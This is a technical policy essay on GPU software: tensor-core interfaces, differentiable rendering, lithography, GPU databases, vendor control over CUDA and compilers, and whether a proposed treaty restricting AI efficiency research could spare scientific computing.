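Newer techniques put a neural network inside the shader. A lighting shader can run to thousands of lines, and Microsoft (2025) wanted developers to be able to replace that code with a small network without changing the rest of the drawing process. The GPU then evaluates a network for each pixel. A network with three layers of 64 × 64 weights takes about 24,600 operations per pixel, or 1.2 × 10^13 a second for a 4K image at 60 frames a second. The example chip from the first section could not keep up even at its peak speed. An A6000's tensor cores could do it with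 less than a tenth of their FP16 capacity.

### Matrix operations in Vulkan and DirectX

Until recently, shader programmers had no standard way to use tensor cores. NVIDIA added a Vulkan extension for using them on its own chips in 2019, according to Phoronix's *Vulkan 1.3.300 Delivers New Cooperative Matrix Extension From NVIDIA*, and Khronos approved a cross-vendor version in 2023. This version is called "cooperative matrix" because a group of threads jointly holds and multiplies a matrix. The "cooperative vector" extensions instead let each thread multiply its own vector by a matrix, which suits running a neural network inside a pixel shader.

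| Feature | Interface | Purpose | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VK_KHR_cooperative_matrix | Vulkan | Matrix multiplication by a group of threads | Ratified; Khronos approved multi-vendor additions to its SPIR-V counterpart on 31 July |
| VK_NV_cooperative_matrix2 | Vulkan | Extended version for NVIDIA chips | Available from NVIDIA |
| VK_NV_cooperative_vector | Vulkan | Small networks in single threads | Not ratified |
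| VK_QCOM_cooperative_matrix_conversion | Vulkan | Qualcomm's addition for its own chips | Not ratified |
| Cooperative Vector | DirectX | Small networks in single threads | Deprecated |
| LinAlg Matrix | DirectX | All of the above kinds of multiplication | Preview since April |
| Compute Graph Compiler | DirectX | Whole neural networks | Private preview planned for the summer |

Microsoft tested Cooperative Vector in preview, then merged it into LinAlg. Microsoft extended LinAlg at the end of May, while LinAlg was still in preview (*Announcing AgilitySDK 721 Preview and an addition to LinAlg*, 2026). AMD had a public test driver in April, while NVIDIA gave its driver to developers on request and Intel planned to add support later.

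Microsoft's *D3D12 LinAlg Matrix Preview* (2026) includes a sample shader that computes C = αAB + βC on 1024 × 1024 matrices. This is the general form of GEMM, which cuBLAS also provides. Each warp takes one 16 × 16 tile of C, loads the 64 pairs of matching tiles from A and B in FP16, and sums their products in FP32. The shader uses the tiling scheme described in the first section.

A second sample leaves the choice of tiles to the driver. Microsoft designed this option for the large matrices in networks like language models, because a developer would otherwise need several kernels to run fast on every chip. Chip makers thus take over the work that Ringlein and colleagues did by timing candidates. Microsoft is also lifting a 32-kilobyte limit on a thread block's shared memory. The limit dates from 2009, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Previews Shader Model 6.10 with New DirectX GPU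 Features*. Two 64 × 64 tiles in FP32 fill all 32 kilobytes, so a kernel had no room to load the next pair.

LinAlg can also help train networks. One of its operations multiplies two vectors to form a matrix and adds the result to a matrix in memory, which is how a program accumulates the gradient of a layer's weights.

The Compute Graph Compiler will accept a complete network in a representation built on MLIR. Like XLA, it fuses operations and plans their memory use. Microsoft designed the underlying interface for any representation built on MLIR, so developers could later use it for other programs. AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm have committed to supporting both the compiler and LinAlg, according to Microsoft's *GDC 2026* (2026).

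### Differentiable rendering

A renderer computes an image from a description of a scene. A differentiable renderer also computes how each pixel would change if part of the description changed slightly, so a program can infer the scene from photographs. Mitsuba 3, from the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, computes these changes with Dr.Jit, a compiler from the same group.

Suppose a lamp of brightness 2 lights a wall, and a photograph shows the wall at 0.6. The wall's brightness is 2a, where a is the fraction of light it reflects. The program starts with a guess of a = 0.5, which gives a brightness of 1.0, and measures the error as (2a − 0.6)², or 0.16. The derivative of that error with respect to a is 4(2a − 0.6) = 1.6. Subtracting a tenth of this from a gives 0.34, and repeating the step gives 0.308, close to the correct answer of 0.3. A real scene may have millions of unknowns, including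 the colours of textures and the positions of surfaces, and one backward pass finds the derivatives for all of them.

Dr.Jit traces the renderer much as JAX traces a program. It derives a second program that computes the derivatives, then compiles both through LLVM for CPUs or into PTX for NVIDIA's GPUs. A single large kernel can follow a light ray through all its bounces, which keeps the intermediate values in registers. This is another example of fusion, but each ray may take a different path, so neighbouring threads do uneven amounts of work.

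Two problems are specific to rendering. The first is memory, because ordinary automatic differentiation stores every intermediate value until the backward pass. A million pixels with 64 rays each, ten bounces per ray and 100 bytes per bounce would take 64 gigabytes. Mitsuba can avoid this storage by generating the same random rays again during the backward pass. The second problem is edges. If a white square covers half of a pixel, moving the square changes the pixel's brightness, but each ray still hits either white or black, so its derivative is zero. Mitsuba needs special methods to recover the missing part of the derivative.

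Researchers use these tools to reconstruct materials and shapes from photographs. Others have used Mitsuba to calculate light patterns for a type of 3D printing that hardens a whole object inside a rotating vial of resin. Sionna RT, NVIDIA's simulator of radio signals in cities, also runs on Mitsuba and Dr.Jit. Graphics programmers can instead use Slang, a shader language with built-in differentiation. Its compiler can turn the same source code into a Vulkan shader or a CUDA kernel.

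### Computational lithography

Chip makers solve a related inverse problem. They print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, but diffraction blurs features this small. The mask therefore has to be distorted in such a way that the blurred print comes out right. Finding the distortion is the largest computing job in chip manufacturing. NVIDIA's library for it, cuLitho, repeats five steps:

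1. Simulate the image that the current mask would print.
2. Measure how far each printed edge is from its target.
3. Propose small moves for segments of the mask's edges.
4. Check the new shapes against rules for what a mask maker can produce.
5. Keep the moves that pass, and start again.

*Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes moving nearly all of this to the GPU. Step 1 consists largely of convolutions, which suit GPUs well, but it often takes only about half the running time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast simulation would then only double the speed of the whole job. Much of the rest is geometry on billions of polygons, with irregular memory access and uneven work per thread. To find neighbouring edges, cuLitho groups them into a tree of nested boxes, the same data structure that games use to find which object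 a ray hits. Its neighbour searches ran 165 times as fast as optimised CPU code.

The team, from NVIDIA and the Belgian research institute imec, tested cuLitho on 25 layouts with 1.6 billion polygons in total. On average, an H200 finished 34 times as fast as the CPU baseline. Adding a neural network that predicts a good starting mask halved the number of rounds and raised the average speedup to 57 times. In the team's model of a factory, using GPUs instead of CPUs cuts the cost of each layer by a factor of only 5.7.

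They spent part of the saved time on masks that still print correctly when the wafer is slightly out of focus. That reduced the speed-up with the neural network to 24 times. Imec then printed wafers and measured them under an electron microscope. The range of focus in which the pattern printed properly grew from 59 to 80 nanometres. The CPU masks in this comparison had no focus correction because it would have taken too much computation, so the experiment confirmed the value of the extra calculation but did not test speed.

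NVIDIA's other figures vary widely, and all are vendor claims. AnandTech's *NVIDIA's 'cuLitho' Computational Lithography Adopted By TSMC and Synopsys For Production Use* relates that in 2024 NVIDIA and the chip maker TSMC reported speed-ups of 45 times for masks with curved shapes and almost 60 times for masks with straight edges. In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) put TSMC's gain at 20 to 50 per cent in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" for the same cost of ownership. Both sets of figures could be right, because if mask calculations take a third of a production cycle, making them 57 times as fast shortens the cycle by about a third. NVIDIA hasn't explained the difference, though, and the later figure is probably a better guide to what a factory gains.

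Neither figure has been publicly and independently checked. The results in *GPU-Accelerated Inverse Lithography Towards High Quality Curvy Mask Generation* (Yang and Ren, 2024) are easier to check. Yang and Ren also work at NVIDIA, but they compared their mask optimiser with leading academic programs on open benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the tests. The tests cover mask quality more than factory economics.

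### Database queries

A company might ask its database for the total value of last year's orders in each country. The database filters the orders by date, matches each order to a customer (a join), and adds up the values by country. These steps read long columns of data and do little arithmetic on each entry, and none of them multiplies matrices. A GPU therefore helps mainly through its memory bandwidth, which is about 3,000 gigabytes a second in NVIDIA's GH200, compared with about 400 in a large CPU server.

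*Rethinking Analytical Processing in the GPU Era* (Yogatama, Yang and colleagues) presents Sirius, an open-source engine that takes over queries from existing databases. DuckDB, a popular database for single machines, still reads the user's query and plans the steps. It passes the plan to Sirius in a standard format that serves as an intermediate representation, and Sirius runs the plan mostly with kernels from libcudf, NVIDIA's library for tables.

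On TPC-H, a standard set of 22 business queries, Sirius was 8.3 times as fast as DuckDB on a CPU machine with the same rental price. That comparison assumes a GH200 price of $1.50 an hour, but the same paper elsewhere gives $3.20, which would reduce the advantage per dollar to about four times. The data was also already in GPU memory, so the result leaves out the time needed to read it from disk. With four GPUs in separate machines, the gain on three queries ranged from 2.4 to 12.5 times, partly because planning and data exchange took more time than the GPU's work.

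Several of the paper's contributors work at NVIDIA, but there is some outside evidence. Sirius also had the best relative running time on ClickBench, a public benchmark with a published ranking, and ran at least 7.4 times more cheaply than DuckDB. Starburst, a database company that is adding the same NVIDIA library to its own engine, reports three to four times as much work per dollar as on CPUs. Starburst has an interest in the result, but its figure agrees with the Sirius result at the higher price.

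### Consumer hardware and data centres

The industrial programs mostly run in data centres, on fairly few chips. The factory in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model needs 353 H200 servers, or about 2,800 GPUs if each server has the usual eight. Differentiable renderers run on a single workstation or gaming card, and their users are mainly researchers and graphics developers.

Neural upscaling and denoising run on consumer hardware in far greater numbers. In 2024 NVIDIA claimed that more than 100 million PCs and workstations had its RTX GPUs, all of which have tensor cores. Nintendo's Switch 2, whose NVIDIA chip also has tensor cores, had sold more than 10 million units by September 2025. HWCooling's *Cooperative Vectors in DirectX to use Blackwell Neural Shaders* explains that recent AMD gaming GPUs perform matrix instructions in their ordinary shader units, while Intel's have dedicated matrix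 units. The companies' figures count machines that could run these networks, but it is less certain how many players switch them on.

Gaming cards can also run language models. The open-source program llama.cpp does this with Vulkan's cooperative matrices, and the driver compiles its matrix shaders the same way it compiles a game's. A limit on matrix kernels in drivers would therefore affect many players. NVIDIA's earlier limit on cryptocurrency mining also relied partly on the driver.

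## How much of this work depends on hardware vendors?

NVIDIA could build a mining limit partly into its driver because programs can't use its GPUs without a driver. Tuned kernels and open compilers also depend on the chip maker, but to very different degrees. A programmer with a better way of tiling a matrix multiplication needs only a GPU and the vendor's toolkit. Using a new circuit on a newly released chip also requires instructions that at first only the vendor can provide.

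### What a vendor controls

Triton and XLA emit PTX for NVIDIA's chips, but no chip runs PTX directly. PTX describes an idealised GPU with unlimited registers. NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, or a similar compiler inside the driver assigns the real registers, orders the instructions and writes machine code for a particular chip. Nearly every CUDA, Triton and XLA kernel on an NVIDIA GPU goes through this step, and NVIDIA does not publish the assembler's source code. It documents PTX thoroughly but publishes little more than the names of the machine instructions it is translated into. AMD and Intel publish manuals for their chips' machine instructions.

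Outside compilers can therefore use a chip's new circuits only once NVIDIA's assembler accepts the instructions for them. NVIDIA added compiler support and matching cuBLAS kernels for its Blackwell generation in version 12.8 of the CUDA toolkit, in early 2025. One of the new cuBLAS formats stores each number in four bits and gives every block of 16 numbers a shared one-byte scale, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. NVIDIA also depends on outsiders, since its intermediate representation for Blackwell is a dialect of LLVM 18.1.8.

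Each version of the CUDA toolkit also needs a recent enough driver. Existing programs keep working with later drivers, but NVIDIA decides which chips get new features. In the CUDA 12.8 release notes, NVIDIA announced that it would soon freeze support for three older GPU generations, including Volta, the generation of the V100 used in Davis's matrix tests.

NVIDIA ships cuBLAS and most of its other mathematics libraries as compiled files. Debian, which packages the CUDA toolkit for its Linux system, notes that the source code is not included and that nobody may modify the files. When a library kernel is slow, users have to wait for NVIDIA to fix it. An update to CUDA 12.6 sped up multiplication in FP8, FP16 and BF16, formats used in AI, on all Hopper GPUs, the generation of the H100. In the notes to the same update, NVIDIA warned that multiplication in FP64, which many scientific programs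 use, might run slower than it should on those chips, and suggested a setting that could help.

A vendor also chooses who sees a chip, its documentation or its driver first, as NVIDIA did with its test driver for LinAlg.

### The CUDA licence

Anybody can download CUDA for free under NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026). Developers may use the toolkit only to write applications for systems with NVIDIA GPUs, and may not modify or reverse engineer it. NVIDIA can end the licence if it decides to stop offering the toolkit in a country. Users must then stop using it and destroy their copies, although programs they have already distributed are unaffected. The licence also requires users to obey US export law and, on request, give NVIDIA information to verify their compliance with the licence.

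These powers have less effect in practice than their wording suggests, because the toolkit works without contacting NVIDIA. A group that ignored a termination could keep using the version it had, but it would lose access to bug fixes and support for new chips.

The most disputed clause bars users from reverse-engineering the toolkit's output, such as compiled kernels, to translate it for another company's chips. One apparent target was ZLUDA, which replaces NVIDIA's driver libraries and compiles a CUDA application's PTX for an AMD GPU, so the user doesn't need the application's source code. Intel and AMD each supported the project for a time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* suggested that Chinese GPU makers may have been the more important target.

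Press reports differ on when the clause appeared. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Halts The Use of CUDA On Other Platforms* dates its appearance in the online licence to 2021. Tom's Hardware found it in the files installed with CUDA 11.6 but not in those of 11.4 or 11.5, while TechPowerUp (2024) says it appeared in 11.5. The clause is still in the 2026 licence text.

The clause covers compiled output, so developers are still free to convert their own CUDA source code. AMD's hipify tool rewrites CUDA source for AMD's HIP platform, and Intel has a similar tool for SYCL. According to Ringlein and colleagues, users of the language-model server vLLM routinely rely on hipify. The clause may also be weaker in the European Union, where the law allows decompilation needed to make independently written programs work together, and voids contract terms that forbid it. It is legally unsettled whether this protects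 a translation layer for a rival's chip.

### What five chip makers publish

| Company | Open | Closed | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Code samples, part of the Linux driver, contributions to Triton | Assembler, cuBLAS and most other libraries | Blackwell support in Triton (March 2025) |
| AMD | Most of ROCm, its GPU software platform, including compiler and libraries | Firmware | Backed an outside Vulkan driver in place of its own (September 2025) |
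| Intel | GPU compiler, much of its oneAPI platform | Tuned MKL library | New compiler stages for Triton (2025) |
| Google | JAX, most of XLA | The part of the compiler that produces TPU code | Work with Meta on running PyTorch on TPUs (from 2025) |
| Huawei | Kernels and tools for its Ascend chips, as promised in 2025 | Compiler, apart from its interfaces | Opening of CANN (announced August 2025) |

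AMD's openness lets outsiders write even the lowest layers of GPU software. RADV, a Vulkan driver for AMD's GPUs on Linux, has its own compiler back end, and most of its developers work outside AMD, many with funding from the game company Valve. In September 2025 AMD discontinued its own open-source driver, AMDVLK, and backed RADV instead.

Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend AI chips, has changed its policy the most. In August 2025 it announced that it would fully open-source CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), its counterpart to CUDA, according to Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025). In *Ascend* (2025), published that September, Huawei promised to open-source all CANN kernels by the end of the month and other core components, including the Ascend C programming language, in December.

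Huawei's open-source plan was narrower in its details than the announcement suggested. According to *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (The Digital Insider, 2025), Huawei would open only the interfaces of its compiler, so developers could see how it lowers their code but couldn't change it. The release was also to cover the existing 910B and 910C chips, so Huawei can keep the software for later designs closed.

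Huawei has since given outside compilers a way to target its Ascend chips. According to Open Source For You, languages such as Triton can produce code for these chips through AscendNPU IR, an intermediate representation built on MLIR. One of its layers fuses operations independently of the chip, and another assigns them to Ascend's cores and memory. Huawei also claims to have pre-trained a 505-billion-parameter language model entirely on Ascend 910B chips, but Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) treats this as unconfirmed. If the claim is true, a developer can train a very large model without NVIDIA software.

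### Triton on Blackwell

Triton is open source, and NVIDIA can't withdraw the copies that people already have. Its developers still needed NVIDIA's help to use Blackwell's tensor cores, which work differently from Hopper's. NVIDIA and OpenAI extended Triton's code for loading tiles ahead of time to support the new tensor cores, so that every kernel using Triton's matrix multiplication could run on them without changes.

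NVIDIA reported that matrix multiplication ran close to the speed of its own libraries and that FP16 attention ran up to 1.5 times as fast as on Hopper. On paper, a Blackwell B200 does more than twice as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100 and has more than twice the memory bandwidth, so the first version of the kernel left part of the chip's extra speed unused. NVIDIA said it was still improving the compiler. Triton also gained support for MXFP4, a four-bit format with twice the speed of FP8, though programmers still had to arrange its numbers in memory themselves.

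Adapting to a new chip can take much longer when a project has to do more of the work by hand. Ringlein and colleagues note that flash_attn, a specialised attention library, took over a year to adapt to Hopper. NVIDIA wanted Blackwell customers to be able to move existing products to the new chip on the first day.

### Meta's port to its own chip

Meta designs AI chips for its own data centres. Its MTIA 2i has 64 processing elements, each with 384 kilobytes of fast memory and two small processor cores. The cores send commands to specialised units, such as one for matrix multiplication, that work on whole blocks of numbers. The chip has no warps or automatic caches, so Triton's GPU compiler was of little use. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps Triton's parser, which turns Python into Triton-IR, and uses a new compiler for everything after it. The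 new compiler is built on MLIR and uses LLVM's tools for the final step.

The new matrix multiplication kernels reached over 80 per cent of the roofline limit, about the same as expert-tuned C++ kernels. Triton kernels now run half the layers in about 60 types of production model at Meta.

The team also moved 16 kernels from GPUs to MTIA. Eleven of them ran directly and fast enough to use, and five needed rewriting:

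- Two calculated memory addresses in a way that the chip's fast copying unit couldn't follow, which took small changes to fix.
- One gave results outside the permitted error, because MTIA handles mixed number formats differently. It needed explicit conversions between formats.
- The remaining two were complex kernels whose optimisations suited GPUs, so the team redesigned them for MTIA.

Some kernels also relied on behaviour that Triton doesn't define. When a tile runs past the end of a list, the kernel masks the surplus positions. Some GPU compilers fill these positions with zeros, so a kernel that sums the whole tile still gets the right answer. Meta's compiler left whatever was already in memory, so the sums were wrong. The team corrected the kernels and checked that they still worked on GPUs.

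Meta had previously designed its own language, KNYFE, which matched expert C++ in speed. Only Meta's most experienced engineers were willing to learn the syntax, and the company abandoned KNYFE for Triton. Meta's port of Triton to its own chip shows that a company can build a competitive back end without NVIDIA, but an outside group would have needed Meta's documentation for every unit and buffer on the chip.

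### What outsiders have achieved

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of an outsider working close to the hardware. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report describes kernels that reserve 20 of each chip's 132 multiprocessors for moving data between GPUs while the others calculate. DeepSeek wrote some of this code in PTX so that the transfers would interfere less with the calculations.

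With 112 multiprocessors left, arithmetic takes about 1.18 times as long. The arrangement saves time if waiting for the transfers would otherwise add more than 18 per cent to each step, which is plausible on a chip with slow links. PTX is part of CUDA, and NVIDIA's assembler still had to turn DeepSeek's PTX into machine code, so some press reports were wrong to claim that DeepSeek had bypassed CUDA.

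ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built a more general tool for the same problem, described in *Triton-distributed* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2025). It extends Triton so that each tile waits only for the data it needs, and the GPU starts with the tiles whose data is already there. Suppose eight GPUs each hold part of a matrix, and each needs the other seven parts for a multiplication. If the transfers take 8 milliseconds and the multiplication takes 10, doing one after the other takes 18 milliseconds, while overlapping them takes 10 in the best case.

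ByteDance's team measured speed-ups of between 1.09 and 45 times over PyTorch with the vendors' communication libraries. Overlapping two tasks can at most halve the time, so the largest gains must come mainly from faster communication kernels. The paper lists no contributors from NVIDIA or AMD, but the compiler still relies on both companies. It translates transfers into calls to NVSHMEM or ROCSHMEM, their libraries for sharing memory between GPUs, and compiles the arithmetic to PTX or AMDGCN.

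Universities have contributed some of the largest gains. Stanford researchers developed FlashAttention, the method behind flash_attn, in 2022, and it is many times as fast as plain PyTorch attention. NVIDIA helped speed up later versions, which use its open-source kernel templates, and its engineers helped adapt the method to Hopper.

Some outsiders have written code at a lower level than PTX. In 2015 Andrew Lavin published a neural-network kernel for NVIDIA's Maxwell chips that reached 96.3 per cent of peak speed. He based it on matrix code for Maxas, an assembler that the programmer Scott Gray had written for these chips without official documentation of their machine code. Programmers have to redo such work for each new generation of chips, and few have the skill or patience for it.

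Porting code between vendors' chips takes less specialised knowledge but a lot of labour, as with AMD's version of flash_attn and the HIP version of GROMACS. Software written by outsiders can also surpass the vendor's own, as VkFFT does on AMD's chips.

Most people who publish on these compilers work for large companies. The MTIA paper has 43 authors, all at Meta. Triton-distributed has 22, of whom 19 are at ByteDance, and six of those 19 also have a university post. Ringlein and his two co-authors work at IBM. Papers on scientific uses, such as LAPIS and the Triton kernels of Zhao and colleagues, come mainly from national laboratories and universities. These author lists are only a rough guide to who writes Triton, XLA and LLVM, since many contributors never publish a paper.

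### Competition authorities and CUDA

France's competition authority examined the market for generative AI in 2024, after consulting about 40 parties and 10 associations (Autorité de la concurrence has published a summary). Its opinion listed potential risks from chip suppliers, including price fixing and unfair contract terms. It also expressed concern about the sector's dependence on CUDA (quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia could face antitrust charges in France*). An opinion of this kind doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

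The authority has a separate investigation into NVIDIA, which goes back to a raid on the company's French offices in September 2023, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. In July 2026 the authority's chief investigator said the inquiry was almost complete. His office still had to choose between issuing formal objections and closing the case, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*.

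The US Justice Department is investigating how NVIDIA's purchases could extend its influence over software. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have asked about the planned $12.93 billion takeover of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They have also examined the December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which affects scientists more directly because SchedMD maintains Slurm, the open-source program that assigns jobs to processors on many supercomputers. NVIDIA has promised to keep Slurm open and supported. The investigation began under President Biden and may end without legal action.

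A successful competition case would probably weaken NVIDIA's hold on this work. For example, if an authority made NVIDIA drop its ban on translation, more CUDA programs could run on rival chips. Competition officials would then be working against any government effort to control efficiency research through a few vendors.

### Which research passes through a few companies

| Kind of work | What the vendor has to provide | Example |
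|---|---|---|
| New instructions, assemblers and drivers | The work itself | Blackwell's tensor cores |
| Closed libraries | The work itself | FP64 emulation in cuBLAS |
| Open compiler's back end for a new chip | Documentation, and often code | Triton on Blackwell |
| Fusion, autotuning and communication | Toolkit | Triton-distributed |
| Kernels for chips already on sale | Toolkit | FlashAttention, DeepSeek's transfers |
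| New algorithms | Nothing | Strassen's method |

The work in the first three rows depends on perhaps a dozen companies, including cloud firms such as Amazon and Microsoft that design their own chips. Vendors have the most influence in the first year or so of a chip's life, when outsiders lack documentation and experience. They also influence every user at once, because the same assembler processes GROMACS's force kernels and a language model's attention kernels.

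Anyone with a GPU and a copy of the toolkit can do the work in the other rows, which includes some of the largest gains. A vendor could slow this work by withholding updates or documentation, but it could do little about the chips it has already sold, because their owners keep the compilers, drivers and libraries they have installed.

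## Could a restriction cover AI uses and spare the rest?

A government that slowed work on GPU software in general would slow simulations as well as AI. Proposals to halt AI development therefore need wording that covers AI but not simulations. The draft that comes closest is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the early creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

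*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Article VIII would also restrict research.

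### Two versions of Article VIII

A second, broader version of the article is on the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| Subject | Version on the book's website | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that raise the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use" | Improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed |
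| Small hardware | Training methods for widely available or consumer hardware | Training methods specifically optimised to evade the thresholds |
| Research on specific applications | No exemption in the article | Permitted and encouraged if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities |
| Chips | Better fabrication and more efficient AI chips | The same |

Neither version mentions kernels, compilers or numerical libraries. The website's wording covers a matrix kernel if the kernel is one of the "methods used to create frontier models". In that case, even a one per cent improvement to cuBLAS counts, because there is no minimum gain. The word "use" also covers kernels that only run finished models. Microsoft's new shader operation for accumulating gradients could fall under the consumer hardware clause, since it helps gaming cards train networks.

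The November wording is much narrower, but two of its terms are open to interpretation. One is "dramatically", which few people would use for the small gains still possible in a well-tuned matrix library. The word probably would apply to the specialised attention kernels that Ringlein and colleagues tested, since they were many times as fast as a plain version.

The other is "computational resources", which could mean operations or chip-hours. A faster kernel does the same number of operations in less time. Scher and colleagues justify restricting research partly with the estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall by a factor of three each year. Kernel and compiler work doesn't contribute to that trend, but it does affect how long a training run takes on a small, unmonitored cluster. They calculate that 16 H100s, working in FP8 at half of peak speed,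 would need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24. Kernels that reached 80 per cent of peak speed would cut the two years to 15 months, and kernels that reached peak speed would cut them to one year.

A definition that counted only operations would therefore exclude nearly all of this software from Article VIII. If the definition counted chip-hours instead, the outcome would depend on how "dramatically" is interpreted. The report's own commentary suggests a broad reading, since it describes a ban on all research that might make AI systems more efficient to train, with no minimum gain.

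In both versions, an international body's research controls division would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions about them and change them over time. Scher and colleagues compare the division to the US agency that decides which information about nuclear weapons is secret.

They hope the restriction can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", though they accept that it may have to be somewhat broad within AI. The exemption for specific applications protects a team that trains a neural network for drug discovery, but it does less for a general matrix library, which serves everybody and so has no specific application. The software that most scientists share therefore gets the least protection from this clause.

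The clauses on chips could harm other fields more directly. NVIDIA's cuLitho calculates masks for advanced chips, so a better version of it is arguably an advance in "the fabrication of AI-relevant chips", even though it trains no general-purpose AI. The commentary suggests identifying AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix units. AMD's MI430X would match that description, despite its large FP64 capacity.

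### Efficiency research in other proposals

Other halt proposals are even less specific about efficiency research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban, but deliberately leaves open which research the ban would cover. Its examples of likely targets are research on frontier and general-purpose AI capabilities, decentralised training and, potentially, chip design.

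*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises several further proposals. One group would cap the operations that chips can perform, license chips and register them. Others would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, or a chip treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of these proposals, as summarised, would restrict efficiency research, although Ansari lists gains in algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to any limit on computing power.

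Existing laws that use such limits do not cover research either. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, regardless of which kernels performed them.

### Six improvements and five dividing lines

*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, argues that AI systems have no distinct software or hardware elements that a government could restrict without impeding ordinary computing, and that only the data they learn from is unique. Whether that is right depends on the piece of software, so it helps to test possible rules on particular improvements.

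Four of the six cases appeared in earlier sections: a faster GEMM, a fused attention kernel, a faster Fourier transform and a solver for sparse fluid problems. The fifth is a new compiler pass (a step in which the compiler rewrites a program), such as a better fusion rule in XLA.

The sixth is a recipe for training in FP8. FP8 is so coarse that a network trained in it naively can stop learning. In the more precise version, the smallest number above zero is about 0.002, so a change of 0.0001 to a weight would round to zero. A program can avoid this by multiplying the change by 1,024 before storing it and dividing by 1,024 later. The product, 0.1024, is stored as 0.1016, so the program recovers 0.000099, an error of under one per cent. A training recipe specifies such scaling factors and which steps must stay in BF16 or FP32.

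A rule could divide AI work from the rest in at least five ways:

- by operation, restricting work on matrix multiplication and attention;
- by number format, restricting kernels and methods in formats shorter than 32 bits;
- by declared purpose, restricting work that its developers say is for general-purpose AI;
- by organisation, restricting work at a list of companies;
- by scale of use, leaving research alone but controlling which software developers may use in large training runs.

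| Improvement | Main users | Operation | Number format | Declared purpose | Organisation | Scale of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster GEMM | AI, science and games | Restricted for all | Restricted below 32 bits | As declared | Depends on the developer | Restricted in large training runs |
| Fused attention kernel | Mostly AI | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Depends on the developer | Restricted in large training runs |
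| New compiler pass | AI, science and games | Unclear | Mostly free | As declared | Depends on the developer | Restricted in large training runs |
| FP8 training recipe | AI | Free | Restricted | Restricted | Depends on the developer | Restricted in large training runs |
| Faster Fourier transform | Mostly science | Free | Free | Free | Depends on the developer | Free |
| Sparse fluid solver | Science and engineering | Free | Mostly free | Free | Mostly free | Free |

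Most of these lines classify the Fourier transform and the fluid solver correctly, because AI developers have little use for either. The fused attention kernel and the FP8 recipe are also fairly easy to classify. Most of the difficulty is with GEMM and the compiler pass.

### Where the lines fail

A restriction based on a list of operations would miss most of the arithmetic in a language model unless the list included GEMM (general matrix multiplication). Including GEMM would also cover nearly all the operations in a large dense solve and most of the work in many quantum calculations. Compiler passes don't fit naturally on such a list because they work on patterns of operations that simulations and neural networks share. The list would also miss the FP8 recipe, which changes how a program stores its numbers and adds no new operation.

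**Number format.** A restriction on kernels that run in 16 bits or fewer would cover the FP8 recipe and attention kernels, which nearly always use those formats. It would also cover the FP64 emulation in cuBLAS, which works on one-byte pieces, and with it ECMWF's spectral transforms, as well as iterative refinement with FP16 factors and the networks that upscale games. A developer could also legally improve a tiling scheme in FP32 and let others adapt it to BF16, since the optimisations that Tariq and colleagues applied worked in both 32 and 16 bits.

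A fluid engineer and an AI company can write the same matrix kernel and truthfully declare different purposes, and once the engineer publishes hers, the AI company can use it. A rule based on declared purpose therefore works only if the purpose is visible in the software itself, as it is with an attention kernel, or if the software stays with its developers. Projects that use AI for science are even harder to handle. Apax, the JAX package for molecular dynamics, trains neural networks for materials science, so the November version of Article VIII would presumably exempt it. But if its developers found a better way to train in FP8, the same method might well work for a language model.

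A restriction could apply only to certain organisations. Scher names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of high-risk organisations that inspectors should watch. A list limited to such companies would miss the original FlashAttention, which came from Stanford, and every new version of cuBLAS, which comes from NVIDIA. Adding NVIDIA would also cover its Fourier and sparse libraries. Adding Google would cover XLA, which would affect scientists who use JAX for model checking and materials research. It could also stop the error checks that run inside Google's search for faster settings.

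Only a restriction based on scale of use can treat the same code differently depending on what a user does with it. Scher and colleagues propose something like this for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, where inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. Under such a rule, a scientist could install a new version of cuBLAS on the day of its release, while a developer of a monitored model would have to wait for approval.

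However, the threshold has to apply to training and not to computing in general, because a large simulation could pass 10^22 or 10^24 operations without involving any AI. At its speed on the dense HPL benchmark, El Capitan does 10^22 operations in about an hour and a half and 10^24 in a little over six days. At its speed on the sparse HPCG benchmark, it would reach 10^22 in less than a week.

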